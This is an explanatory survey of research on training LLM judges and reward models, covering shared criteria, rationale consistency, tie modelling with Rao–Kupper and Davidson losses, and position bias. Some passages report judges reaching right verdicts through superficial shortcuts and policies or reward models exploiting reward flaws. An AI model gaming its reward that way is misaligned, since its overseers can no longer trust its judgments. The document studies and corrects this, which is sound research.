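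A pointwise judge can still be unfair if it applies different standards to different responses. It might write criteria about physics for the 30-word explanation of the blue sky and omit the 20-word limit, then put the limit first for the 13-word explanation. In *CE-RM*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) prevent this by having the judge write its criteria from the prompt alone, then apply them to every response. They first tested the idea on Qwen3-Max, a prompted judge. Sharing criteria instead of writing new ones for each response raised accuracy by 0.3 points on a benchmark with two responses per prompt, by 1.0 on one with four and by 1.5 on one with six. The benchmarks differ in other ways too, so the number of responses may not explain the whole pattern.

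CE-RM-4B, a 4-billion-parameter judge, was first trained in a short supervised stage on examples from Qwen3-Max and then on 5,700 preference pairs. For each pair, it wrote four sets of criteria and used each set to score both responses twice. This lets an ordinary preference label train the criteria as well as the scoring. Suppose one set leads to scores of 8 and 6 for the preferred response and 7 and 5 for the other. The preferred response wins three of the four possible comparisons, so the criteria get a reward of 0.75. The judgment that gave the 8 gets a reward of 1 because 8 is higher than both opposing scores, while the one that gave the 6 gets 0.5 because 6 is higher than only one.

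CE-RM-4B scored 74.6 on RewardBench 2 and 73.7 on JudgeBench. Hu and colleagues also used it to train Qwen3-8B, then tested the trained model on Arena-Hard, where a prompted model judges the answers. Qwen3-8B's creative-writing score rose from 14.4 to 49.1, compared with 39.9 when it was trained using a similar judge that had been trained without shared criteria. This is good evidence for shared criteria, but it would be stronger if people had judged the answers instead of another model. Criteria written in advance can miss something unexpected in a response, so CE-RM lets the judge adjust a score for reasons outside its list.

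### Supervised, offline and online training

Reinforcement learning takes a lot of computation and is sometimes unstable, which makes it hard to use on millions of examples. Xu and colleagues instead trained their FARE judges on 2.5 million examples by repeated supervised fine-tuning. About a third of the examples were pairwise comparisons, and the rest covered other kinds of judging, such as finding the wrong step in a solution. For each example in a batch, the judge wrote four judgments. The developers kept one of the correct judgments at random, or dropped the example if all four were wrong. They then fine-tuned the judge on the judgments they had kept and used the updated judge to write judgments for the next batch. The training text always came from a recent version of the judge, so the judge didn't have to imitate another model's reasoning.

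Xu and colleagues also avoided having the judge write its own reference answer, which J1 often does. A wrong reference can mislead the judge, and solving a problem is often harder than checking a solution.

FARE-20B beats J1 70B on all three benchmarks they share, with 64.3 against 60.0 on JudgeBench, 74.4 against 72.9 on PPE Correctness and 90.5 against 82.7 on RM-Bench. Most of the RM-Bench lead came from the starting model, gpt-oss-20B, which scored 89.9 before any judge training. On JudgeBench and PPE Correctness, gpt-oss-20B scored slightly lower than J1 70B, with 59.4 and 71.7, until FARE training raised its scores above J1 70B's. The training made a much larger difference on a test of tool use, raising the score from 61.3 to 76.7. A prompted GPT-5 still did far better than FARE-20B on JudgeBench, with 84.9.

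FARE is trained only on correct judgments, but Huang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Think-J*, found that wrong ones are useful too. They began with 707 varied and difficult preference pairs, for which DeepSeek-R1 wrote the reasoning. Fine-tuning on these pairs alone raised Llama 3 8B's RewardBench score from 68.8 to 76.5. They then trained the judge further on about 10,000 preference pairs, using several methods.

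The offline method uses a second model, the critic, which is given a verdict and writes reasoning that leads to it. The critic argues for the wrong verdict if the judge got the pair right, and for the right verdict if the judge got it wrong. Each pair therefore yields one good and one bad judgment, and the judge learns from both through a mix of DPO and ordinary fine-tuning. The online method is GRPO with rewards for the right verdict and the right format.

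| Training method | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 68.8 | 77.4 |
| Fine-tuning on correct judgments only | 74.8 | 79.8 |
| Offline, with critic | 83.2 | 83.3 |
| Online, PPO | 73.2 | 79.8 |
| Online, GRPO | 84.1 | 85.3 |

These RewardBench scores show a large benefit from learning what to avoid and a much smaller one from training online. The choice of online algorithm mattered more, since PPO did far worse than the offline method. Huang and colleagues think the extra model that PPO trains to predict rewards made training less stable. Their result suggests that FARE loses useful information with every wrong judgment it discards. It doesn't rule out FARE's approach, though, because their dataset was small and FARE repeats the process many times with new judgments from the improving judge.

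### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

A judge rewarded only for its verdict may learn to guess the winner from superficial features and write a plausible justification. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Alibaba's Qwen team, measured how often judges give the same reasons as people.

Rationale consistency measures how fully a judge's reasons match those of human annotators. The human reasons come from HelpSteer3, a dataset in which annotators explained their preferences. GPT-5 split each explanation into separate, specific reasons and dropped vague ones. The judge under test then listed its five main reasons before giving a verdict, and another model matched them one to one with the human reasons. A complete match scores 1, and a human reason that the judge misses, contradicts or states only vaguely scores 0. The total is divided by the number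 of human reasons, so a judge that finds three of four scores 75%, and the results are averaged over all examples. One broad reason can't match several human ones, so a judge can't raise its score by being vague. Two different matching models produced nearly identical results.

In one example, a user wanted advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100. People preferred the response that named the product and kept each advertisement under 100 characters. Two prompted models, OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini, chose the same response. o3's reasons included that the other response broke the limit and left out the name. o3-mini's reasons included the winner's emoji and its heading, which described the advertisements as under 100 characters, but o3-mini didn't check whether they were. None of its reasons matched the four that people gave. Over the whole test, the two models were about equally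 accurate, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. The best of the 19 prompted models reached only about 40% on that measure.

Training a Qwen judge on verdicts alone lowered its rationale consistency from 25.1% to 21.1% on HelpSteer3 and from 23.9% to 16.8% on creative writing. The share of its reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%.

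Wang, Liu and colleagues propose multiplying the usual verdict reward by a reward for matching the human reasons, which is higher when the matches come early in the judge's list. Suppose there are four human reasons, and the judge's first and third reasons match two of them. The share of the judge's reasons that match is 1/1 after the first reason and 2/3 after the third, so the combined reward is (1 + 2/3) / 4 = 0.42 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. When they rewarded the reasons alone, the judge gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning.

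| Trained judge | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, verdict reward | 83.6 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3 14B, combined reward | 86.7 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3 30B, verdict reward | 84.9 | 75.7 |
| Qwen3 30B, combined reward | 87.1 | 82.0 |

The combined reward raised rationale consistency to 37.2% on HelpSteer3, the source of the training data, but only to 25.3% on creative writing, slightly above the untrained model. A policy trained with this judge as the source of reward scored 69.1 on Arena-Hard's creative-writing prompts, compared with 62.0 for one trained with the verdict-only judge. The difference on the benchmark's other prompts was about two points, within the margin of error.

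The study calls a right verdict with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment", a term that usually describes a model that behaves well in training while pursuing a different goal. The experiments show a judge taking shortcuts because its reward allowed them, and give no evidence of a hidden goal. Low consistency doesn't always mean bad reasoning, since a judge may identify a real flaw that the annotator left out. The improvement on JudgeBench is more convincing because it doesn't depend on agreeing with anyone's explanation. The main obstacle to using the method widely is that it needs written human reasons, which most preference datasets lack.

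### Scalar and generative judges trained on the same data

Generative judges usually choose better than scalar models trained on the same preferences, but the margin varies widely. On the same preference data, Huang and colleagues' judge beat a scalar model by 8.0 points on RewardBench when both started from Qwen 2.5 7B, but by only 0.2 when both started from Llama 3 8B. The generative judge also performed better with poor data. When Huang and colleagues split a dataset into four groups by estimated quality, the scalar model matched or beat the generative judge on the two best groups but fell below chance on the worst, while the generative judge's performance stayed fairly steady.

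Song and colleagues made a similar comparison with Qwen3-32B and 21,000 pairs from HelpSteer3. Averaged over RM-Bench and JudgeBench, the scalar model scored 71.6, the pointwise generative judge 77.1 and a pairwise generative judge 77.7. Before any training as a judge, the same Qwen model scored 72.9 when prompted to judge pointwise. Much of the generative judges' lead therefore seems to come from retaining the model's ability to reason, which the scalar model can't use because it outputs only a number.

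The *RRC* experiments by Wang and colleagues showed that a generative judge can lose most of this lead when its probabilities are used as rewards. They trained two judges on the same 40,500 HelpSteer3 labels but gave only the generative one the annotators' written explanations. They first computed its rewards with the usual method, in which the judge compares each sampled response with one reference response from the policy. The reward is the probability the judge assigns to the token that names the sampled response as the winner.

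Written reasoning pushes this probability close to 0 or 1. Once the judge has written that A explains the physics better, "A" is almost certain to be the next token, whether A is slightly better or far better. If five of eight sampled responses beat the reference, those five get rewards close to 1 and the other three get rewards close to 0, so in GRPO an excellent response earns almost the same reward as one that barely won. Removing the reasoning brings back intermediate probabilities but gives up part of the judge's advantage. Those probabilities also reflect the judge's confidence, which isn't the same as how much better the response is.

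Wang and colleagues solve this by using only the verdicts. In the first version, the judge compares each sampled response with all the others, and a response's reward is proportional to its number of wins. If the verdicts form a cycle, a correction step looks for the ranking that contradicts the fewest of them. In the second version, the judge compares each sampled response with a fixed set of "anchor" responses written by a reference model, and the reward depends on how many anchors the response beats.

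The table gives the trained policy's score on AlpacaEval 2, where a prompted model compares the policy's answers with a baseline's. The policy wrote out its reasoning before answering. It scored 27.4 before reinforcement learning.

| Source of reward | 3B judge | 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar model's score | 30.5 | 33.2 |
| Generative, probability after reasoning | 31.4 | 35.8 |
| Generative, probability without reasoning | 32.4 | 35.1 |
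| Generative, wins against other samples | 36.4 | 38.7 |
| Generative, wins against anchors | 35.8 | 39.4 |

The generative judges beat the scalar models by 0.9 and 2.6 points when probabilities were used as rewards. Counting wins instead increased the lead to between 5.3 and 6.2 points. A majority vote over eight verdicts per comparison raised the best result to 41.3.

Win counts preserve the order of the responses but lose some information about the distances between them. If three responses have true quality 0.90, 0.30 and 0.29, accurate verdicts give them two, one and no wins, as if they were evenly spaced. Comparing the responses with anchors of varied quality can preserve more of this information, because several anchors may fall in the large gap and none in the small one.

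Anchors save computation only when the group of responses is large. Comparing eight responses with eight anchors takes 64 judgments, while comparing every pair of the eight responses takes only 28. With 100 responses, eight anchors take 800 judgments instead of 4,950. The anchors must also stay good enough to beat some of the policy's responses, because responses that beat every anchor all get the same reward. Wang and colleagues found that 8 or 16 anchors gave most of the benefit and that results levelled off or fell slightly at 256, perhaps because so many responses from one model repeat one another.

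## Deciding what a tie means and training on tied pairs

Almost every preference dataset contains pairs with no clear winner. Before training on them, a developer has to decide what annotators should mean by "tie", because the word can describe several situations that need different treatment.

### What annotators mean by a tie

An annotator may call a tie because two responses are equally good, such as two correct explanations of why the sky is blue that differ only in wording. Both responses can also be bad, as when one claims that the sky reflects the sea and the other that air contains blue dye. The annotator may suspect that one response is slightly better, but the difference is too small to be sure. The responses may also have different strengths, as when one explains the physics and the other keeps to the word limit. A dataset may also record a tie because annotators chose different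 winners, even though none of them thought the responses were equal.

A judge should give equal scores to two equally good responses, but not necessarily to two bad ones. In *SoliReward*, Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025) trained a scalar reward model for generated videos. Annotators marked one video at a time as a pass or a fail on a specific question, such as whether bodies looked deformed. The researchers treated any two passes as tied but never paired two fails, because one failed video may be far worse than another. They argue that treating two fails as tied would make the reward model worse at telling videos apart. Five annotators also agreed more when marking single videos than when comparing pairs, with chance-corrected agreement of 0.49 versus 0.35.

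*EditReward* (2025) trains a judge of edited images. When two images tie overall but each is better on a different aspect of quality, it includes the pair in the training data twice, once with each image as the winner. It reports that this made training smoother. For a judge that gives each image a single score, though, the two opposite labels just push the scores together, as an ordinary tie label would.

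Whether a small difference counts as a tie depends on the labeller. In *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) asked two general models whether the responses in each pair of Anthropic's public HH-RLHF dataset were "equally good". Out of more than 160,000 pairs, Llama 3 70B found 847 ties and Qwen2 72B found 3,553. Annotators therefore need a rule for how small a difference must be to count as a tie, or the number of ties will mostly reflect their own thresholds.

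### Draws between chatbots

Voters on Chatbot Arena declare a draw in 30% to 40% of comparisons. The site's rating system, like those used in chess, treats a draw as a sign that two models are equally strong and moves their ratings closer together. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, tested that assumption on three sets of human votes: 106,000 on text conversations, 24,000 on search and 30,000 on images.

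They went through the votes in chronological order, predicting each outcome from the current ratings and then updating the ratings. Skipping the update after every draw improved accuracy by about 1% to 3% relative to updating after every vote, depending on the rating system, even though draws were still among the outcomes to predict. The absolute gain is small. With Bradley–Terry ratings on the search data, for example, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. Skipping updates for the same number of randomly chosen votes changed almost nothing, so the gain didn't come from using less data.

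Draws depended more on the query than on how closely matched the models were. Tang and colleagues prompted GPT-4.1 to rate 3,000 queries from 0 to 5 for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 37% more likely on very easy queries (risk ratio 1.37) and 35% more likely on highly objective ones (risk ratio 1.35). The gap between the ratings of the two models being compared made almost no difference, though draws were slightly rarer when the gap was in the widest tenth.

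These results are about how to rate models, whereas a trained judge scores responses. If a strong model and a weak one both answer correctly that the capital of France is Paris, the draw is little evidence of which model is stronger, but the two responses are equally good. So even if ignoring draws makes sense for a leaderboard, it may not for a judge's training data. If draws in preference data are also more common on easy, objective prompts, dropping them would remove a disproportionate number of those prompts.

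### What a forced choice hides

Many preference datasets don't let annotators call a tie. Suppose readers have to choose between the two explanations of the blue sky and split evenly. They may all be unsure which is better, or half may firmly prefer A and the other half B, perhaps because they disagree about the word limit. They may also all see a tie and pick at random.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, a paper for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, proved that anonymous forced votes can't separate these cases, however many votes there are. They describe each pair with three quantities:

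- μ is the average preference, from −1 if everyone chooses B to 1 if everyone chooses A.
- τ is the lasting disagreement between people. It is the variance, across readers, of each reader's own average answer.
- α is the share of answers that would be neither A nor B if readers had that option.

They assume that a reader who would rather not choose picks A or B with equal probability. The share of votes for A is then (1 + μ)/2, which depends only on μ. The same votes fit every combination of τ and α that satisfies two conditions:

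α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

Many readers may see a tie even when a clear majority chooses one response. If 73% of readers choose A, μ is 0.46, and α could be as high as 0.54. In that case 46% of readers prefer A, nobody prefers B, and half of the remaining 54% pick A by chance.

Asking the same person about the same pair twice resolves the ambiguity, and so does offering a third answer.

| What lies behind an even split | A reader asked twice gives different answers | Readers who choose "neither" if allowed |
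|---|---|---|
| Every reader wavers between A and B | 50% | 0% |
| Half always choose A, half always choose B | 0% | 0% |
| Every reader sees a tie and picks at random | 50% | 100% |

A developer can measure τ by asking the same people the same questions again. It is twice the difference between how often two different people disagree and how often one person disagrees with their own earlier answer. In the second row, different people disagree half the time and nobody disagrees with their own earlier answer, so τ is 1. The developer can measure α by using the third answer. Both methods are needed because repeated questions can't distinguish the first row from the third, and the third answer can't distinguish the first row from the second.

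The cases also call for different responses. Collecting more labels per pair will average out annotators' wavering, but lasting disagreement between annotators is a reason to personalise the model, and a high α is a reason to ask the user for more information. A single third option still mixes ties with refusals and with pairs that annotators find impossible to compare. To separate "both good" from "both bad", annotators need a button for each.

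The proof assumes that a person's two answers are independent, given that person's general leaning. Real annotators may remember their first answer and repeat it, which would make an uncertain preference look firm. Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on synthetic data, with 512 forced votes per pair, far more than a normal preference dataset has. But the gap between the two kinds of disagreement can be averaged over many pairs with only a few labels each, so a developer could estimate the typical τ from a modest sample.

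*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* shows that the differing preferences of a population can be identified from rankings of three or more responses, but not from choices between two.

### Two models with room for ties

Statisticians extended the Bradley–Terry model to ties in two ways, and developers now use both in preference training. In the formulas below, a stands for exp(s(A)), b for exp(s(B)) and d for the margin s(A) − s(B).

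P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper published theirs in 1967. They began with a reader whose perception of the difference in quality varies around the margin d according to a logistic distribution. Bradley–Terry is the case in which the reader picks A whenever the perceived difference is above zero. Rao and Kupper reasoned that people can't detect very small differences, so they added a threshold, ln θ. The reader picks A if the perceived difference is above ln θ, picks B if it is below −ln θ, and otherwise calls a tie. The chance of exceeding the threshold is 1 / (1 + exp(−(d − ln θ))), which gives:

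P(A wins) = a / (a + θb)

P(B wins) = b / (θa + b)

P(tie) = (θ² − 1)ab / [(a + θb)(θa + b)]

The tie probability is one minus the sum of the other two probabilities. When θ = 1, the threshold is zero, so the tie probability is zero and the model reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

Roger Davidson's model of 1970 starts from two requirements. The odds between the two winners should stay as they are in the Bradley–Terry model, so P(A wins) / P(B wins) = a/b. The probability of a tie should be proportional to the geometric mean of the two winning probabilities, which is the square root of their product. The first requirement means that the winning probabilities are ka and kb for some number k. The tie probability is then kδ√(ab), where δ is a weight that sets how common ties are. Since the three must add up to one, k = 1 / (a + b + δ√(ab)), and therefore:

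P(A wins) = a / (a + b + δ√(ab))

P(B wins) = b / (a + b + δ√(ab))

P(tie) = δ√(ab) / (a + b + δ√(ab))

Suppose A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.0, so the margin is 1. Dividing a and b by b leaves 2.72 and 1. With θ = 2, the Rao–Kupper probability that A wins is 2.72 / 4.72 = 0.58. With δ = 1, Davidson's three terms are 2.72 for A, 1 for B and √2.72 = 1.65 for a tie, so A wins with probability 2.72 / 5.37 = 0.51.

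| Model | Margin | A wins | Tie | B wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 0 | 0.50 | – | 0.50 |
| Rao–Kupper, θ = 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Davidson, δ = 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Bradley–Terry | 1 | 0.73 | – | 0.27 |
| Rao–Kupper, θ = 2 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Davidson, δ = 1 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

(Some rows don't add up to exactly 1 because of rounding.)

The two models give the same probability of a tie when the responses are equal, but diverge as the margin grows. At a margin of 4, the probability of a tie is 3% under Rao–Kupper and 12% under Davidson. Davidson's model therefore suits data in which annotators sometimes call a tie even though one response is clearly better.

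Papers write the parameters differently, so a value copied from one paper may mean something else in another. The Rao–Kupper parameter appears as θ, ν or k, and sometimes as its logarithm. The δ used here follows *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (Firth, Kosmidis and Turner, 2019). *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses 2ν instead of δ, so δ = 1 corresponds to ν = 0.5. It is safer to compare settings by the probability that two equal responses tie, which is (θ − 1)/(θ + 1) in the Rao–Kupper model and δ/(2 + δ) in Davidson's. Chen and colleagues assumed that equal responses tie half the time, which means θ = 3 or δ = 2.

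### How each treatment of ties changes the margin

Developers often drop tied pairs. Chen and colleagues note that Meta discarded pairs of similar responses when it trained Llama 3 on preferences.

The margin a judge learns depends on whether ties are dropped, given a random winner or kept as a third outcome. Suppose the true margin is 1 in favour of A, and a developer has enough labels to measure every probability exactly. If readers behave as in the Rao–Kupper model with θ = 2, they prefer A with probability 0.576 and B with probability 0.155, and otherwise call a tie. Dropping the ties leaves odds of 3.7 to 1 for A, so a Bradley–Terry reward model learns a margin of ln 3.7 = 1.31. Giving each tie a random winner changes the probabilities to 0.71 and 0.29, and the learned margin to 0.90.

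| How readers behave | Ties dropped | Ties split at random | Ties kept, matching model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rao–Kupper, θ = 2 | 1.31 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Davidson, δ = 1 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 1.00 |

Dropping ties doesn't change the margin between two responses under Davidson's model, because the model sets the odds of one winning rather than the other to the Bradley–Terry odds. Under the Rao–Kupper model, dropping ties exaggerates the margin. Assigning each tie a random winner shrinks it under both models.

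Liu, Ge and Zhu derived a general formula for random splitting when readers follow the Rao–Kupper model:

learned margin = d + ln[(2θ + (1 + θ²)exp(−d)) / (1 + θ² + 2θ exp(−d))]

The added term always has the opposite sign to d, so it shrinks the margin towards zero, by at most ln((1 + θ²)/(2θ)). That limit is 0.22 for θ = 2 and 0.96 for θ = 5. Smaller margins lose a larger share. With θ = 5, a true margin of 1 becomes 0.58, a loss of 42%, while a true margin of 4 becomes 3.08, a loss of 23%.

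None of these distortions changes which response scores higher, so with plenty of data they wouldn't affect accuracy on decisive pairs or the choice in best-of-N. They matter more in reinforcement learning, where GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels only uniform shrinkage.

A developer can also give each tie a label of 0.5, halfway between a win for A and a win for B. The loss is then the average of the Bradley–Terry losses for an A label and a B label. This equals the average loss under random splitting, so it shrinks margins in the same way but without the noise of arbitrary winners. *RENEW* (2026) compared this label with dropping ties in three simulated puzzle environments. The models learned to predict what happens next in the puzzle, and a program supplied the preferences. The differences were small and inconsistent, perhaps because a tie there meant that two predictions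 had exactly the same error.

All the losses that use ties are lowest when a tied pair has a margin of zero, but they push the margin towards zero with different strengths. At a margin of 1, the slope of the loss is 0.42 for Rao–Kupper with θ = 2, 0.23 for the 0.5 label and 0.16 for Davidson with δ = 1. Dropping ties removes this push, so the reward model may give two equally good responses very different scores.

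That can harm the model trained afterwards. Lian and colleagues point out that the ordinary loss doesn't restrict how scores vary among good videos. A reward model may therefore score some good videos much higher than others because of a superficial feature, and a generator trained on those scores will learn to produce that feature. To reduce these differences, they gave pairs of passing videos a label of 0.5, and the scores of good videos became more concentrated.

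### Experiments with human ties and artificial ones

*Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test with real human ties. Professional annotators compared 182,000 pairs of generated videos, choosing A, B or a tie on visual quality, motion quality and fit to the prompt. The researchers then trained two scalar reward models under identical settings, one with the Bradley–Terry loss and one with the Rao–Kupper loss at θ = 5, which assumes that equally good videos tie two-thirds of the time.

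On held-out pairs, the Bradley–Terry model gave many tied videos clearly different scores, so a developer couldn't have told those ties from real preferences. The Rao–Kupper model kept the score difference near zero for most ties while still separating clear winners from losers. The gain in this comparison was therefore in calibration, meaning how well score differences reflect the strength of people's preferences.

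Chen and colleagues used both tie models in DPO, which trains a policy instead of a judge. The policy implies a score for each response, equal to a constant β times the logarithm of the response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under a fixed reference model. The difference between two responses' scores serves as the margin, so a developer can replace the Bradley–Terry formula with Rao–Kupper or Davidson.

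Chen and colleagues had no pairs that people had labeled as ties, so they constructed them. For translation, they generated 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic quality measure. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. For summaries, they first trained a model with ordinary DPO, then treated the pair with the smallest margin for each prompt as tied.

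Adding these ties to ordinary DPO, with the marginally better response treated as the winner, made the policy's translations and summaries worse. With the Rao–Kupper or Davidson loss, the policy trained with ties reached about the same best quality as one trained on clear pairs alone, and it stayed closer to the reference model. This helps because a policy that moves far from its reference model is more likely to exploit flaws in the reward.

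The effect on margins was much larger. The table shows how well three trained policies classified new translation pairs as clear or tied by the Rao–Kupper rule, with β = 0.1. The last column is the standard deviation of the margin on tied pairs, where the ideal is zero.

| Training | Clear pairs correct | Tied pairs correct | Spread of margins on ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 87.1% | 33.1% | 13.2 |
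| DPO, ties added with a forced winner | 72.0% | 62.1% | 4.8 |
| Rao–Kupper DPO, ties kept as ties | 74.5% | 71.7% | 1.3 |

The policy trained only on clear pairs gave one response a near-certain chance of winning in most tied pairs. Training on ties corrected this but made the policy get more of the clear pairs wrong. The Davidson version had a slightly different trade-off under its own rule, with 79.6% of clear pairs and 67.9% of tied pairs correct. Since BLEURT defined the ties in both training and testing, these figures show that a policy can learn one program's definition of a tie, which may differ from a person's.

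Liu, Ge and Zhu also had no ties labelled by people, which they name as the main limitation of their work. In a simulation with known rewards, training with the Bradley–Terry loss on randomly split ties gave an average margin error 0.02 to 0.04 larger than training with the Rao–Kupper loss. They then used the ties that Llama and Qwen had found in HH-RLHF to fine-tune Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with ordinary DPO and with a Rao–Kupper version at θ = 5. To reduce bias, one of the two prompted models labelled the ties and the other judged the resulting policies. The Rao–Kupper version won a larger share of comparisons as the proportion of ties in the training data grew, reaching well above 50% when the data contained only ties.

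That last result is good evidence that forcing winners on tied pairs can harm a policy, but it doesn't show that the policy learned anything useful from the ties. In DPO the policy normally starts as a copy of the reference model, so every margin starts at zero, which is already the ideal value for a tie. Training on ties alone should therefore leave the policy almost unchanged. Ordinary DPO, by contrast, needs a winner for every pair and learns from whichever response is labeled the winner.

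*Reward Lightning* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used the Rao–Kupper loss to train a stronger video reward model, which gives each video a scalar score. It was trained on about 64,000 pairs, some of them labelled as ties based on human ratings. Annotators rated each video from 1 to 3 for motion, fit to the prompt and visual quality, and the developers added up the ratings with double weight on the first two. They counted a difference of at most one point as a tie, so a video with better motion can tie with an otherwise equal video that fits its prompt better. They also discarded pairs in which neither video was acceptable on all three counts, which removed the ties between two bad videos.

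The reward model agreed with people on 72.2% of pairs in a benchmark that includes ties and on 86.6% when ties were left out. The reward model by Liu, Liu and colleagues scored 61.3% and 73.6%. Both used the Rao–Kupper formula with a parameter of 5, so the tie-aware loss can't explain the difference. The newer model was built on a much larger base model and trained on different data.

The Rao–Kupper loss pulls the scores in a tied pair together but, like Bradley–Terry, still rewards wider margins on decisive pairs. Cheng and colleagues found that their model learned to exploit superficial flaws in very easy pairs, such as a real video against a generated one, and became less sensitive to small differences. They therefore stopped rewarding a wider margin on an easy pair once it exceeded the running average for difficult pairs. Without this cap, accuracy with ties included fell from 72.2% to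 62.2%.

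## Getting a verdict: response order, repeated samples and the option of a tie

A pairwise judge can change its verdict when the two responses swap places. Suppose a judge compares a 30-word and a 13-word explanation of why the sky is blue, and picks whichever comes first. The usual fix for this position bias is to run the judge in both orders, accept a winner only if the verdicts agree, and call a tie if they conflict.

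Repeating a comparison in the same order doesn't expose position bias. In *A Benchmark for Long-Form Medical Question Answering* (2024), prompted GPT-4o and Claude models judged each batch of answers three times in each order. Their verdicts were inconsistent in about 4% of cases when the order stayed the same. Changing the order changed the majority verdict in 17% of cases, even though the prompt told the models to avoid position bias. The researchers recorded those cases as ties.

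Such a tie records a contradiction between two verdicts. The judge never found the responses equal, and one of them may be clearly better.

### What a split vote contains

Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, took apart the ties of two prompted judges, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma4-31B. Each decision rested on four votes, from two differently worded prompts with both response orders. A 2–2 split can then arise in three ways:

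- In a position tie, all four votes go to the response shown first, or all four to the one shown second.
- In a prompt tie, each wording produces the same choice in both orders, but the two wordings produce different choices.
- In a mixed tie, the judge picks whichever response comes first under one wording and whichever comes second under the other.

Every pair came from a benchmark that marks one response as better, so a tie was never the right answer. Each row of the table counts the splits in 3,200 decisions. Temperature controls how random a model's output is, and at 0 the output hardly varies.

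| Judge and temperature | 2–2 splits | Position ties | Prompt ties | Mixed ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1 | 601 | 386 | 100 | 115 |
| Qwen, 0 | 929 | 909 | 1 | 19 |
| Gemma, 1 | 240 | 232 | 4 | 4 |
| Gemma, 0 | 250 | 245 | 2 | 3 |

In 905 of Qwen's 929 splits at temperature 0, all four votes went to the first response. Random variation in the votes can't explain this, because it would produce as many mixed ties as position ties on average. Feng and colleagues also tried to shift the bias by telling Qwen, in a sentence added to its prompts, that Candidate B, always the second response, was usually better. Ties in favour of the first response fell from 11.0% to 4.2% of decisions, and ties in favour of the second rose from 1.0% to 3.1%. A similar test on Gemma was inconclusive. Since the first response was always labelled A, the counts don't show whether the bias is toward the first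 position or the letter.

Position bias can produce many ties even when the judge picks the better response more often than not. Suppose a judge picks the better response in 60% of its verdicts, and we collect four independent votes, two in each order. If order has no effect, the better response wins a majority 47.5% of the time and the votes split evenly 34.6% of the time. Suppose instead that the judge is always right when the better response comes first but right only 20% of the time when it comes second. Its average is still 60%, but the better response wins a majority only 36% of the time and the votes split evenly 64% of the time. Breaking even splits with a coin flip gives an accuracy of 65% in the first case and 68% in the second.

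The rule for splits can therefore change an experiment's conclusion. On a set of 40 pairs, lowering Qwen's temperature from 1 to 0 raised the share of splits from 19.1% to 38.8%. Estimated accuracy fell by 1.9 points when splits counted as ties and rose by 8.0 points when they were decided by coin flip. The 9.8-point difference between these two changes is clearly different from zero, although neither change is on its own.

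Voting in both orders isn't always worth the extra verdicts either. On 120 new pairs, a single verdict was right 78.7% of the time and four balanced votes 76.2%, averaged over both judges, both temperatures and both rules for splits. Voting was right less often because it produced many ties, but it also picked fewer wrong winners. It was the better choice when a tie did little enough harm compared with an error. The break-even point was between 0.48 and 0.79 times the harm of an error, depending on the judge and the temperature. A developer who can pass tied pairs to a person should probably use voting, while one who needs a winner for every pair gains less from it.

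If a judge's verdict changes when the two responses are swapped, that is some evidence that the pair is close. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) prompted six models to compare school texts by readability and student essays by quality, with human ratings as the reference. On the quarter of readability pairs with the closest ratings, GPT-5.4-mini kept its verdict after a swap 66% of the time, compared with 96% on the quarter with the widest gaps. But the much weaker Gemma-3-4B kept its verdict on only 9% of the closest pairs and 46% of the widest, so a pair may be far apart even when its verdict changes.

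Over the 12 combinations of judge and text collection, consistency on the pairs with the widest gap correlated at 0.90 with how well a judge's overall ranking matched people's, compared with only 0.25 for consistency on the closest pairs. A swap test on clearly unequal pairs is therefore more useful for choosing a judge than one on pairs of every kind. The direction of the bias also depended on the task. Among pairs where Ministral-3-14B's verdict changed with the order, it favoured the first text in 89% of readability pairs but in 2% of essay pairs, so a correction fitted on one task could make verdicts on another worse.

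### Flips in a pairwise judge, ties in a pointwise one

A pointwise judge has no position bias, but it can give both responses the same score. Whitehouse and colleagues compared the two problems in J1, their trained judge. In the table, a pair is "undecided" if a pairwise judge's verdict changed with the order of the responses, or if a pointwise judge gave both the same score. A pair is "correct" if a pairwise judge picked the better response in both orders, or if a pointwise judge gave the better response a higher score.

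| Judge | PPE Correctness: correct | Undecided | JudgeBench: correct | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, prompted, pairwise | 30.2% | 44.1% | 32.3% | 37.4% |
| J1 8B, pairwise | 39.1% | 36.8% | 42.0% | 27.7% |
| J1 8B, pairwise, consistency reward | 43.9% | 28.7% | 45.4% | 26.0% |
| J1 70B, pairwise | 61.2% | 21.9% | 60.0% | 20.6% |
| Llama 8B, prompted, pointwise | 42.9% | 25.1% | 46.3% | 26.9% |
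| J1 8B, pointwise | 53.8% | 9.4% | 57.7% | 8.0% |
| J1 70B, pointwise | 65.0% | 13.7% | 60.0% | 16.6% |

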